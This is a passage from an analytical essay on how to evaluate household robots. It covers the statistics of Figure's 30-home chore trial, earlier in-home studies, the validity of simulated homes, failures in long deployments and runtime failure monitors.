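| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying all the toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Park points out that Figure gives the overall rate without Index as 9% in its text but 8% in its chart. The counts work out to 8.3%. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

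Scoring whole chores doesn't show how well the robot handled single objects. If its successes with the four towels were independent, a 62% success rate for all four would mean about 89% for each. On the same assumption, a 40% rate for all 14 toys would mean about 94% for each. GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) makes a similar point about a rival, Sunday Robotics, which counted each garment as a separate trial and reported folding 778 of 785, or 99.1%. At that rate, a robot would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, well above Figure's 62%, though the two companies tested different fabrics under different conditions.

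### What the comparison shows about the data

Pretraining was the only difference between the two policies, so it probably accounts for the gain of 48 percentage points. The comparison does not show how many of the remaining 183 failures happened because the homes were unfamiliar. To find that out, Figure would need to also test a policy trained on data from the test homes, as Physical Intelligence did for π0.5.

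The closest comparison is with Helix 02, Figure's previous policy, which learned from data recorded where Figure tested it. Tencent Technology reports that Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much data for the chore. This suggests that many of the 183 failures would have happened in a familiar home too. The evidence is weak because Helix 02 also started from a different pretrained model.

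A robot that fails 44% of the time in every home, including those in its training data, generalizes well but is unreliable. Figure's 56% success rate therefore does not by itself show that its method fails to generalize. According to GeekPark, the robotics entrepreneur Nikolai Ensslen argued after the announcement that it did, because a system that generalizes should work every time in a new place. Tony Zhao, a co-founder of Sunday Robotics, made the sounder criticism that useful work takes both generalization and reliability.

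It is also unclear how new the homes were to the robot. Figure checked the objects against the data for the three chores, but Index is far larger. *Introducing Index* reports that people in 108 countries had downloaded Figure's recording app and that the company was processing 30 minutes of video every second. Tencent Technology reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data. At Index's rate of collection, 1.90% of one day's uploads would be about 820 hours before filtering. Helix 2.5 may therefore have learned from a great deal of towel folding in homes much like the 30. The trial is still informative, because the homes of Figure's future customers would resemble those in Index in the same way.

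Index contains 116 different environments per 1,000 hours, or one for every eight or nine hours of video. Figure discards clips that closely resemble earlier ones and rebalances the rest with quotas for tasks and groups of similar clips. Both steps widen the training data's coverage, but its proportions no longer reflect daily life.

### Why 420 runs count as fewer

Figure made an average of 14 runs per home, so the 420 runs were not independent. Runs in one home tend to succeed or fail together, which statisticians call clustering. For example, a bed jammed against a wall makes every attempt at that bed harder. Treating the runs as independent would give a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points on the 56%, but that ignores the clustering.

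Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single result, and $r$ the correlation between two runs in the same home. The total number of successes in $m$ runs in one home has variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2$, where the second part comes from the pairs of runs. For $n$ runs spread evenly over many homes, the variance of the overall success rate is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)r\big] .$$

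Independent runs would give the same variance if there were only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

of them. This is the effective sample size. The table applies the formula to Figure's trial.

| Correlation $r$ | Equivalent independent runs | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 183 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 117 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 30 | 17.7 |

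Estimating $r$ requires results for each home, not just the totals. An assumed value of 0.2 would mean that individual homes' success rates are typically about 22 percentage points above or below the average, which seems plausible for homes that differ in bed height, floor space and light.

ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Figure recorded at least one success in each of the 30 homes. If every home had 14 runs and success rates across homes followed a beta distribution, a common choice for modelling proportions, the chance of this result would be about 70% with clustering of $r$ = 0.2. With $r$ = 0.5 it would be only 3%, so clustering that strong is unlikely.

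The benefit of pretraining exceeds the margin of error at any level of clustering. Even if $r$ were 1, so that each home counted as a single run, the margin would be about 20 points, and the difference between the two policies was 48 points.

More runs in the same homes would have added little, because as $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of homes divided by $r$, which is 150 here. Seven runs in each of twice as many homes would have kept the total at 420 but been equivalent to about 191 independent runs.

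*SimVLA* (2026) reports 2,120 real runs of a robot that puts away dishes and pours from bottles, all in a mock kitchen, a pantry and one home. In the home, the researchers ran each policy ten times on each of two tasks. The researchers can compare the policies quite precisely in those three places, but they can't tell from a single home how much homes differ.

### Which homes the 30 stand for

The margin of error covers only the chance variation from sampling homes from some larger group. Statisticians call the list they sample from the sampling frame. Figure's sampling frame was, at best, homes that a company could rent in the Bay Area in 2026.

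That frame probably leaves out much of what makes homes difficult. GeekPark's writer thought the places in the video still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. ifanr notes that rented homes offer different layouts but not necessarily the mess of daily life, such as Lego on the rug or a charging cable down the side of the sofa. A home rented for a trial is also unlikely to have a family living in it, so the robot probably won't have to work around a toddler.

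The mess was staged. An adult who scatters 14 toys for a robot may spread them more evenly than a child would, and will not leave a half-built tower that someone wants to keep. Zhidx's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which a person also hands the robot the basket. Figure at least applied the same starting conditions to both policies, and ifanr describes the evaluation as blind. Blinding matters because people who knew which policy was about to run could unintentionally make its scene easier.

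The 56% result also doesn't show how well the robot would handle glassware, hot pans or bleach. The chores involved toys, towels and bedding, which are hard to break and unlikely to hurt anyone, so a failure usually wastes only time. The success counts don't give an accident rate either, because they don't distinguish a run that somebody stopped for safety from one that ended with a towel on the floor.

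All 30 homes were in one region, and the clustering formula cannot correct for that because data from one region cannot show how regions differ. The bed-making result has little bearing on homes where people sleep on charpais or straw mats. Even for the company selling in Norway, the result would justify running a trial there but could not replace it.

### Earlier trials and why robots failed in them

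Researchers were testing robots in unfamiliar homes well before Helix 2.5. In *Robot Learning in Homes* (2018), Gupta, Murali and colleagues built a mobile robot arm for under $3,000 and used it to collect 28,000 grasp attempts in several homes. They then tested it on new objects in homes that had supplied no data. The model trained on home data did 43.7% better than one trained on laboratory data. This was early evidence that the source of the training data matters, but the laboratory data also came from a different robot, which may explain part of the improvement. Because its hardware was cheap, the arm often missed the point it was aiming for, which made the records of successful and failed grasps unreliable. A model that allowed for these errors did 10% better than one that did not.

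*On Bringing Robots Home* (2023), by Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues, describes Dobb-E, a system that learned from recordings New York University and Meta made of 22 homes. Over 30 days, the researchers tested it on 109 tasks in 10 homes in and around New York, and it succeeded 81% of the time.

Dobb-E's 81% is higher than Figure's 56%, but its trial was not zero-shot. For each new task, somebody spent about five minutes demonstrating it in the home, and the system then trained for about fifteen more. The 81% therefore measures how well the robot performed after brief training in the home. The researchers' problems included strong shadows and uneven demonstrations by non-experts. A maker could plan for shadows with a better list of conditions, but a list that describes only the home would not include poor demonstrations.

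*OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) combined existing models for recognizing objects, navigating and grasping, without training any of them on the test homes, although somebody first had to scan the room with a phone. In 171 attempts across 10 homes, the robot picked up a named object and dropped it in a named place 58.5% of the time. Assuming the same correlation of 0.2 between attempts in the same home, the 171 attempts give about as much information as 40 independent ones, and the margin of error is 15 percentage points.

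The researchers also sorted the failures by cause. The system went to the wrong object in about 9% of attempts, chose a grasp that was hard to carry out in 8%, and had a hardware failure in another 8%. These three causes account for about 25 percentage points of the 41.5% failure rate, and a longer list of smaller problems accounts for the rest. Of the three main causes, only the first is clearly about recognizing what is in a home, so better-matched images would have prevented a minority of the failures.

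OK-Robot's success rate rose to 82% in cleaner, uncluttered surroundings. Clutter alone may therefore matter as much as the choice of robot, which is a reason to be cautious about any trial where staff prepare the rooms. Needing uncluttered rooms would also make a robot less practical as a product, since customers would have to tidy up before using it.

### A general-purpose model in one kitchen

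OK-Robot's approach has since become more capable, because a single general-purpose model can now do most of the planning. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) connected OpenAI's Astra model to a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen new to the system. The team, from Stanford University and the California Institute of Technology, asked the robot to gather coffee bags and throw away spoiled cartons. In a second task, a person said they had forgotten their medicine, and the robot fetched it from a drawer out of view.

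Huh and colleagues' system was not trained on data from the kitchen where it was tested, but it did use data collected there. The robot first explored the room, recording video, depth images and laser scans, and Astra built a digital copy of the kitchen from them. This was an automated mapping visit and has the usual weakness of such visits, which is that the copy becomes outdated when things are moved.

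Astra chooses from a small set of skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up or opening a drawer, and separate software moves the robot's joints to carry them out. Leiphone's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」* notes that the robot cannot wipe a table if nobody has built a wiping skill, however well the model understands the request. Building the digital copy also adds cost, and the robot pauses between skills while it waits for the model. One advantage for somebody checking the data is that the maker can test each skill separately in many homes.

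The demonstration shows that a humanoid can do a long chore in a room without a policy trained for that room. It is nearly useless for estimating how often HomeBody would work elsewhere. Even if the researchers had picked the kitchen at random and the robot had been certain to succeed there, the calculation used earlier for stairlifts gives an upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/1}$, or 95%, on the share of kitchens where the system would fail. A video of a finished task also doesn't show how many attempts came before it.

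### Choosing homes for a claim about all customers

Suppose the maker of the kitchen robot wants to claim a success rate for all its customers. It first has to decide how much each home counts toward that rate, because there is no natural weighting. If it counts every household equally, it can draw households at random from its list of buyers or advance orders, so that each has a known chance of selection.

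A company with no customers yet needs another list of homes to sample from. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 residential units. A random sample of those units would be better than 30 homes chosen for convenience, though it would represent only Brookfield's residents. The company could also sample addresses from housing registers in the countries where it plans to sell.

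The sample can favour difficult homes. If 5% of customers have a toddler and a small kitchen, a random sample of 100 homes would contain about five such homes, too few to learn much. The maker can visit 30 of them instead and then give them a combined weight of 5% in the overall result.

Refusals are harder to deal with, because the households that say no may have the more difficult homes. Let $q$ be the share of selected households that agree and $s$ the robot's success rate in their homes. Without any assumption about the others, the rate $A$ for all selected households satisfies

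$$qs \;\le\; A \;\le\; qs + (1-q) .$$

If 60% of the households asked agree to take part and the robot succeeds in 80% of runs in their homes, its success rate across all the households asked could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. This range reflects only the uncertainty about the homes that refused, and it does not shrink as the trial grows. The maker can narrow it by paying households to take part, or by asking those who refuse a few questions about their pets, floors and children and comparing their answers with those of the households that agreed.

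In these trials, the robot should work with the family's own belongings, as the family left them, while people and pets go about their day. Family members should phrase the requests themselves. Someone from the company will probably still need to stand by with a stop button, and the company should report each use of the button separately from ordinary failures.

The number of homes needed then depends on how many runs the maker does in each. For a margin of 5 percentage points around a success rate of 56%, with $r$ again at 0.2, the maker would need about 378 homes with one run in each, 177 with three, or 97 with fourteen. The last option takes nearly 1,400 runs but far fewer visits, and visits are probably the main expense.

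Whatever the maker chooses, it should publish the results for each home. Readers could then calculate $r$ instead of assuming it, and see the share of homes where the robot reached an acceptable success rate. The precision of that estimate depends much more on the number of homes than on the number of runs. If a robot reached an acceptable rate in 27 of 30 randomly chosen homes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all homes would run from 73% to 98%.

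Even a trial designed this carefully is too small to rule out serious accidents. By the rule of three, if the robot visited 177 random homes without an accident, it could still cause one in up to 1.7% of homes during visits of the same length. Among 100,000 customers, that would be up to 1,700 homes.

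## Simulated homes as a substitute for real ones

Simulation lets a maker test its robot in homes it can't visit. If a family refuses to take part in a trial, the maker can simulate a similar home. It can also test dangerous situations, such as a toddler reaching for a hot pan, without putting anyone at risk. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated robot about seven times faster than a real one on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, 30,000 tasks that would take one real robot 45 days would take less than a week, and a hundred cards could finish them in two hours.

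A maker that uses simulated homes has to show that they match real ones. Simulated images can differ from real ones in ways that affect the robot's policy, and simulated objects can weigh, slide or bend differently. Even if every simulated home is realistic, the program may generate too few of the homes and events that customers' robots will encounter.

### Appearance and physics

For tasks with rigid objects, errors in simulated appearance seem to cause more inaccuracy than errors in simulated physics. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined real motion with simulated images in *PolaRiS* and concluded that visual mismatch was the main source of error. Correcting only part of the mismatch can make simulated results less accurate. When Li, Hsu and colleagues tested three policies on opening and closing drawers, simulated and real success rates differed by 27 percentage points on average.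 Correcting the appearance of the drawers and the robot, but not the background, widened the gap to 33 points. Also adding a photograph of the real background reduced it to 14.

The same researchers varied the weight of a simulated drinks can from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction by a factor of eight. The correlation between simulated and real results across six policies stayed above 0.95, although such changes shifted individual success rates by up to 15%. Inaccurate physics therefore had little effect on the ranking of policies but did change their predicted failure rates. Jain and colleagues note that current simulators still have difficulty modelling soft materials, so simulation would probably have helped least with the towels and bedding in Figure's trial.

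### Domain randomization

An engineer who does not know what a customer's kitchen looks like can train the robot's policy across deliberately varied simulated conditions, which is called domain randomization. Before each run, the simulator draws new values for properties such as the brightness of the lamp, the colour of the worktop and the weight of the carton. If $\xi$ stands for these values and $p(\xi)$ for the distribution the engineer has chosen, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average success:

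$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[\text{success}(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

Developers vary simulated homes widely in the hope that the robot will treat a real kitchen as just one more variation. The method has worked for walking robots and for robot hands that turn objects. It can also train a policy on full and empty cartons that look identical, but the policy still needs some way to sense force to tell them apart.

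Randomized scenes are less useful for testing. Li, Hsu and colleagues averaged simulated results over scenes with varied backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table textures. The average correlation with real results was 0.78, compared with 0.92 when they copied the look of the real scene. The average success rate also depends on $p(\xi)$, the distribution from which scene conditions are drawn, which may not match how often each condition occurs in customers' kitchens.

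### Ranking robots and predicting how often they fail

A company can use a simulator to choose between versions of a robot or to predict how often one version will fail. A simulator can rank versions correctly and still predict their failure rates badly. Suppose three versions fail in 2%, 3% and 4% of simulated runs, and in 10%, 15% and 20% of real ones. The simulator ranks them correctly, and the Pearson correlation $r$, which measures how closely the simulated and real rates follow a straight line, is exactly 1. But each predicted failure rate is a fifth of the real one. A company that only sells robots with a failure rate below 5% would wrongly approve all three versions.

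Most studies report measures that suit the choice between versions. Besides $r$, they often give Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which compares only the order. Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced another measure, the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the simulator reverses } i \text{ and } j],$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. Confusing two policies that perform almost equally costs little, while confusing a good one with a bad one costs a lot. In the example it is zero.

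Absolute agreement needs a different measure. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, uses the mean bias error, which is the average of simulated minus real success rates. In the example it is +12 percentage points. Positive and negative errors can cancel out, so the mean bias can be close to zero even when individual predictions are inaccurate.

Real results can resemble the invented example. Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that copy the test set-ups of two common robots. They compared six policies on one robot and three on the other, across eight tasks and about 1,500 trials. The table shows the results for opening drawers, with up to 27 real trials per policy.

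| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 81.5% | 60.1% |
| RT-1, after 15% of training | 70.4% | 46.3% |
| RT-1-X | 51.9% | 29.6% |
| RT-2-X | 33.3% | 15.7% |
| Octo-Base | 14.8% | 0.9% |
| RT-1, at the start of training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The simulator ranked the policies perfectly, with $r$ at 0.98, but its success rates for the first five were 14 to 24 points too low. The real figure for the sixth is unreliable because the operators stopped its drawer trials after two runs for fear of damaging the robot. Adding a constant to every simulated result would not have corrected the errors, because on closing drawers the simulator underestimated RT-2-X by 29 points and overestimated RT-1-X by 15. The researchers wanted a quick guide for developers choosing between policies, not exact agreement with real results.

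### Later comparisons with real robots

Jain and colleagues turn a short video of a real place into a simulated copy, usually in less than an hour. They tested four policies in six real scenes and their copies, running each policy 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in each copy. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. On LIBERO, the older benchmark that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* extends, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

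Four policies are few for such a comparison, since a random ranking of four would be perfect one time in 24. *WorldComposer* (2026) also tested four policies, on three tasks, and reports a correlation of 0.91. Its simulated and real success rates were close to equal, which is some evidence of absolute agreement. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a large simulated benchmark, compared simulated and real results on only one task. Two of the three policies succeeded in both settings, and the third failed in both.

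*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is a harder test because it compares three simulators on the same five policies and nine tasks, using 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The average rank correlation with real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. Even 0.70 is not impressive for five policies, since a random order would do at least that well about 12% of the time in a single comparison.

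SIMPLER's average Pearson correlation was 0.40, far below the 0.92 reported in 2024. The policies, the robot and the tasks had all changed, so it is unclear which change lowered the correlation. Still, a maker cannot assume that a simulator validated on one generation of robots will work for the next.

The study also checked whether the same changes caused failures in simulation and reality. On real robots, unfamiliar objects caused the most failures, followed by new layouts, while changes in appearance had very little effect. REALM reproduced that pattern. In VLA-Arena, new layouts caused the most failures and unfamiliar objects caused far fewer. A kitchen robot's maker who relied on VLA-Arena might therefore collect data at many more counters when the robot instead needed practice with more kinds of objects.

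Both this study and *PolaRiS* got better agreement by briefly training the policies on simulated demonstrations before testing them. This raised REALM's rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. However, the tested policy is then no longer quite the one customers will get, and Jain and colleagues found that too much of this training made agreement worse.

Some newer simulators use a neural network to generate video of the results of a robot's actions, instead of calculating the physics. In late 2025, Jain and colleagues found that one of them, Ctrl-World, often produced impossible events when the robot touched an object, and that it clearly misranked the robot policies. Seven months later, *RoboWorld* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.989 between scores from its video simulator and those from RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials, across eight policies. Running all eight took 100 hours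 on one high-end graphics processor. Agreement improved as the trials covered more environments and tasks.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A maker can estimate how far its simulator is off by running the robot in some real homes and in simulated copies of the same homes. Let $Y_i$ be the real score in home $i$ and $f_i$ the score in its copy. With $n$ such pairs and $N$ further simulated homes, the corrected estimate is

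$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

Suppose the kitchen robot succeeds in 92% of 5,000 simulated homes. In 50 real homes it succeeds 74% of the time, compared with 90% in simulated copies of those same homes. The real success rate is 16 points lower, so subtracting 16 points from 92% gives a corrected estimate of 76%.

How much this helps depends on whether the same homes are difficult in simulation and in reality. With a very large $N$, the variance of the estimate is about $\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)/n$, while real trials alone would give $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$. If real and simulated scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $c$, then

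$$\mathrm{Var}(Y-f) = 2(1-c)\,\sigma^2 ,$$

which is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only when $c$ is above 0.5. This correlation is between homes for a single policy, whereas the earlier studies mostly compared policies. A simulator could rank every policy correctly and still be useless for predicting which kitchens will give one of them trouble.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the method on objects instead of homes. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a photograph. A robot trained only to put a tomato on a plate then tried to do the same with the others, each from five starting positions. The researchers used 60 objects as pairs and added up to 700 simulated ones.

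The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. The correction narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score, and saved about a quarter of the real trials. Testing 60 objects both in simulation and on the real robot gave about as much precision as testing 75 to 80 on the real robot alone. For another policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving about a fifth. Without that policy's most difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about zero and the method saved no trials.

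These savings are useful but modest, and running more simulations would not increase them much, because once $N$ is large, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the $n$ real trials.

### Forecasting failures from edited images

Sometimes a maker only needs to know which conditions are likely to cause problems. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this without simulating any motion. (Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail.) An image-editing model changes one thing in ordinary pictures from the robot's cameras, such as adding a person beside the table or making the light blue. A second model discards edits that did not work.

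They then pass each edited image through the policy's network and measure how far its features are from those of ordinary images. They set a threshold so that the share of ordinary images beyond it equals the policy's failure rate under ordinary conditions, about 35%. The predicted failure rate under a new condition is the share of edited images beyond that threshold.

The researchers checked the forecasts in more than 500 real trials, using two grasping policies and 12 conditions. The predicted success rate was off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and actual difficulty were 0.8 and 0.7. With about 20 real trials per condition, even perfect forecasts would appear to be off by an average of at most about 9 points, so the 10-point error is nearly as low as the experiment could show. The 19-point error probably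 includes a real forecasting error, although the paper attributes errors of this size largely to noise.

Some of the vulnerabilities were hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference. The method correctly predicted that the height would matter much more than the person. The researchers then collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the method predicted the worst performance. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions, and two to five times as often under other colours of light and background.

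For a kitchen robot, this method would help decide with little effort which conditions to test first, although someone still has to think of the conditions. It cannot detect a full carton that looks empty, and the shadows in the edited images are not always realistic. It also uses only the first image of each run, so it would miss a problem that arises later, such as spilled coffee.

### Which homes a generator produces

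Unlike researchers who copy a particular real scene, a program that invents homes has to decide what a typical home contains, and it has to do so thousands of times. In *Chinese researchers tackle AI training bottleneck for household robots*, Jiang (2026) reports on one such program, Kairos-HomeWorld, which turns a sentence of text into a furnished home. It comes from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and Ace Robotics, a start-up that expects such simulated homes to speed up the training of real robots.

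*HomeWorld* (Li, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates simulated homes. A language model draws the floor plan, an image generator suggests furniture, another model corrects the arrangement, and the program then places small objects on tables and shelves. Each stage has its own source of assumptions about homes.

| Part of the home | Where it comes from | What it could misrepresent |
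|---|---|---|
| Floor plan | 314,000 plans from one online property site | homes that nobody advertises there |
| Furniture and small objects | a general-purpose image generator | objects rare in the generator's own training images |
| Weight and stiffness | another model's estimates | full and empty cartons that look alike |
| Lighting | fixed rules, with a main light near the centre of each ceiling | dim lamps and glare from windows |

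The floor plans are the most realistic part, since they describe real homes, but the researchers kept fewer than a third of the 1.084 million images they started with, discarding those that their software could not read reliably. The process does not add people or pets.

The program also removes some of the disorder of real homes. It moves furniture that blocks a doorway, and it removes or shifts small objects that overlap or stick out over an edge. This corrects mistakes by the image generator, but families leave pushchairs in doorways and pan handles over the edge of the counter. Even if the generator produced a lamp cord looped through the handle of a pitcher, the program would probably undo that arrangement.

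Li, Ju and colleagues evaluated the generated homes mainly by whether they were plausible. All the rooms were connected in 87.7% of 500 generated floor plans, compared with 72.6% for an older rule-based program. Thirty people preferred the new method's furnished rooms to those of three other methods for reasonableness, beauty and complexity. The evaluation did not involve robots or compare the generated homes with a survey of what real homes contain. The generated homes average just over 15 objects that a robot could move, barely more than the number of toys Figure's staff scattered for a single run.

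Other generators cover a wider range. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) offers more than 230,000 indoor scenes and reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real results for picking up objects. Nearly half of the scenes were made with a language model, using prompts that combined 101 types of place, from homes to museums and cat cafés, with descriptions of imaginary people. The researchers chose the types of place partly to suit their library of 3D objects, so the proportions don't match any country's housing. The extra variety also came with less reliable physics. In these scenes, only 65.2% of doors, drawers and similar objects moved properly when tested, compared with more than 93% in the other collections tested. *RoboHome*, published in November 2026, is a newer generator of whole homes, intended for robots that move around and handle objects in long tasks.

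A poor selection of homes can make an estimate badly wrong even when every home is simulated perfectly. In the earlier example of clear and cluttered kitchens, if the generator cluttered only one kitchen in ten, the robot would succeed 91.5% of the time in simulation but only 70.5% of the time in customers' kitchens.

Paired trials would not correct this error. The robot does equally well in each real kitchen and its copy, so the average difference is zero and the estimate stays at 91.5%. The correction is valid only if the additional simulated homes come from the same population as the real homes in the pairs. Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this condition because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. They took their additional objects from a public library and removed the kinds that had no counterpart among the real objects.

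Simulation makes the success rates $a_i$ in the formula $A = \sum_i w_i a_i$ much cheaper to estimate, including those for conditions too rare or dangerous to stage. The shares $w_i$ come from the generator's settings unless the maker replaces them with measurements from real homes. Even with measured shares, a million runs in simulated homes without looped cords would not help the maker estimate how often its robot will pull a pitcher off a table by snagging a cord.

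## Evidence from robots already in use

Robots in daily use encounter looped cords, fringed rugs and visitors even if nobody included these in a simulator. They also work long enough to encounter rare conditions. Figure's 420 runs had about a 4% chance of including a condition that occurs in one run in 10,000. A thousand robots doing ten runs each a day would encounter it about once a day.

### What ended long deployments

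*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes wheeled robots that worked in an elderly-care home and in offices, where they guided visitors, assisted in walking therapy and checked for open fire exits. Over four deployments, the robots worked for 104 days and travelled 116 kilometres. The longest run without an expert's help lasted 28 days and ended when the motors stopped responding to commands. Of the seven runs in 2015, one ended when a decorator switched the robot off, two ended because of bugs in the team's own software, and four because of faults in other hardware or software.

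Other long deployments had similar trouble. The care robot in *Lio* (2020) completed 85.5% of its daily deliveries between February and May 2020, and failures usually came from faulty sensors, charging problems and lost network connections. The robot in *Sobi* (2021) patrolled one floor for 16 days, covered 66.6 kilometres and needed help four times, twice because its software never sent the signal to return to the charger. Faults like these have little to do with whether a robot's data match its surroundings, so collecting more images would not fix them.

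Some faults appear only after a robot has run for a long time. *AutoInspect* (2024) reports on an inspection robot that spent 49 days at a research facility and needed 25 interventions. Several came from a bug in the position-tracking software that appeared only after heat had built up and slowed the processor. The researchers think they might have missed it without a long deployment. Total operating hours can therefore be misleading if the individual runs are short. Hawes and colleagues compare their robots with the CoBots, four earlier robots that logged 1,279.5 hours and more than 1,000 kilometres, but in 3,199 separate runs averaging 23 minutes. A run of that length would not reveal a fault that takes a day of heat to appear.

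The STRANDS team had expected carpet and programmed its robots to send more power to the motors when they got stuck on it, but this worked in only 16 of 263 attempts. (One stuck robot could account for many attempts.) Lio's users sometimes interacted with it through its head, which people in wheelchairs could not always reach. A survey of floors and furniture would not have revealed that problem, because it depends on the people in the room.

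These robots mostly drove around and carried things, and their makers programmed much of their behaviour by hand. A humanoid with a learned policy will probably fail for a different mix of reasons, so the old failure counts are a poor forecast of its failures.

### From controlled tests to public places

*Testing Service Robots in the Field* (Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger) follows a disinfection robot, the Kelo AD, through ten months of tests in 2020 and 2021 as it went from prototype towards product. The robot's ultraviolet lamps can harm people, so it has to detect anyone nearby and switch the lamps off. The written detection tests varied the person's distance, angle and posture, but most used one person, in one room, in natural light.

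The developers also held informal sessions in which one of them tried to break the robot. These sessions revealed unusual cases that the risk assessment could have missed, and the developers added the useful ones to the formal tests. By the end they had run more variations than their test document listed. An environment model should grow in this way, but here it depended on having an inventive colleague and a real building.

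A German panel studied the same transition with three robots between 2023 and 2025. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that a litter-collecting robot on a synthetic lawn mostly missed things outside the categories it was built for, such as rubber bands and cable ties. On a real lawn in Munich, it missed 7 of the 23 items the panel had placed, mostly because it steered around people and skipped the ground near them. Some bottle caps had also sunk into the grass, where the suction could not lift them. On gravel, with nobody in the way, it collected all 15 items. More training pictures of litter might have helped with the rubber bands, but not with the people or the sunken caps.

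A second robot cleaned a pedestrian underpass in Ulm. It removed all ten coffee spills in a closed-off area, but in the later public test it spread the coffee around. The paper does not explain the difference. It lists two models from the same manufacturer among the robots used and reports that nobody systematically recorded software versions, so a different model or software version, rather than the new setting, may be the cause.

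The panel ran its safety tests only under controlled conditions and did not repeat them in public, reasoning that the robots had not changed. This reasoning is weak because the surroundings had changed. In the controlled tests, the litter robot's camera had already failed to detect a thin chrome pipe standing in for the leg of a charcoal grill. Each evaluation lasted one day and included only one or two scored runs per robot, so the study provides good evidence about the kinds of mismatch but almost none about how often they occur.

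### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor is meant to detect a mismatch between a robot's training data and its workplace while the robot is working. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present FIPER, a monitor that needs no examples of failure. They first recorded successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

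FIPER then computes a score for unfamiliarity using two small neural networks. One network, $g$, has random weights that never change. The other, $f$, learns to reproduce the outputs of $g$ on observations $o$ from the successful runs. The score is the distance between their outputs:

$$s(o) = \lVert f(o) - g(o) \rVert .$$

The two networks produce similar outputs for familiar observations, but their outputs diverge for unfamiliar ones because $f$ was not trained on them. FIPER adds up the scores over a short window, so a single odd image does not cause an alarm.

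A second score measures uncertainty in the policy's choice of action. The policy generates many possible sequences of movements for the same observation, and FIPER measures how scattered they are. The score is fairly low if the sequences fall into two tight groups, such as passing a chair on the left or on the right, and higher if they are spread over everything in between.

FIPER also uses the successful runs to set a threshold for each score, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs, say 5%, would exceed it. This guarantee holds only if the new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. FIPER raises an alarm when both scores are above their thresholds, and the robot can then slow down, ask for help or stop.

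FIPER uses the second score because unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. Sinha and colleagues point out that it hardly matters if a delivery drone fails to recognize a distant bird of an unknown breed, but that the drone could crash if it fails to recognize a nearby tree. They argue that a monitor should judge the effect on the whole system and not just the novelty of the image. Farid and colleagues' task-driven detector judges this effect by counting failures after they happen, whereas a monitor has to decide in advance. For the kitchen robot, new wallpaper should raise the first FIPER score without making the policy's choice of movements uncertain, so it should not trigger an alarm.

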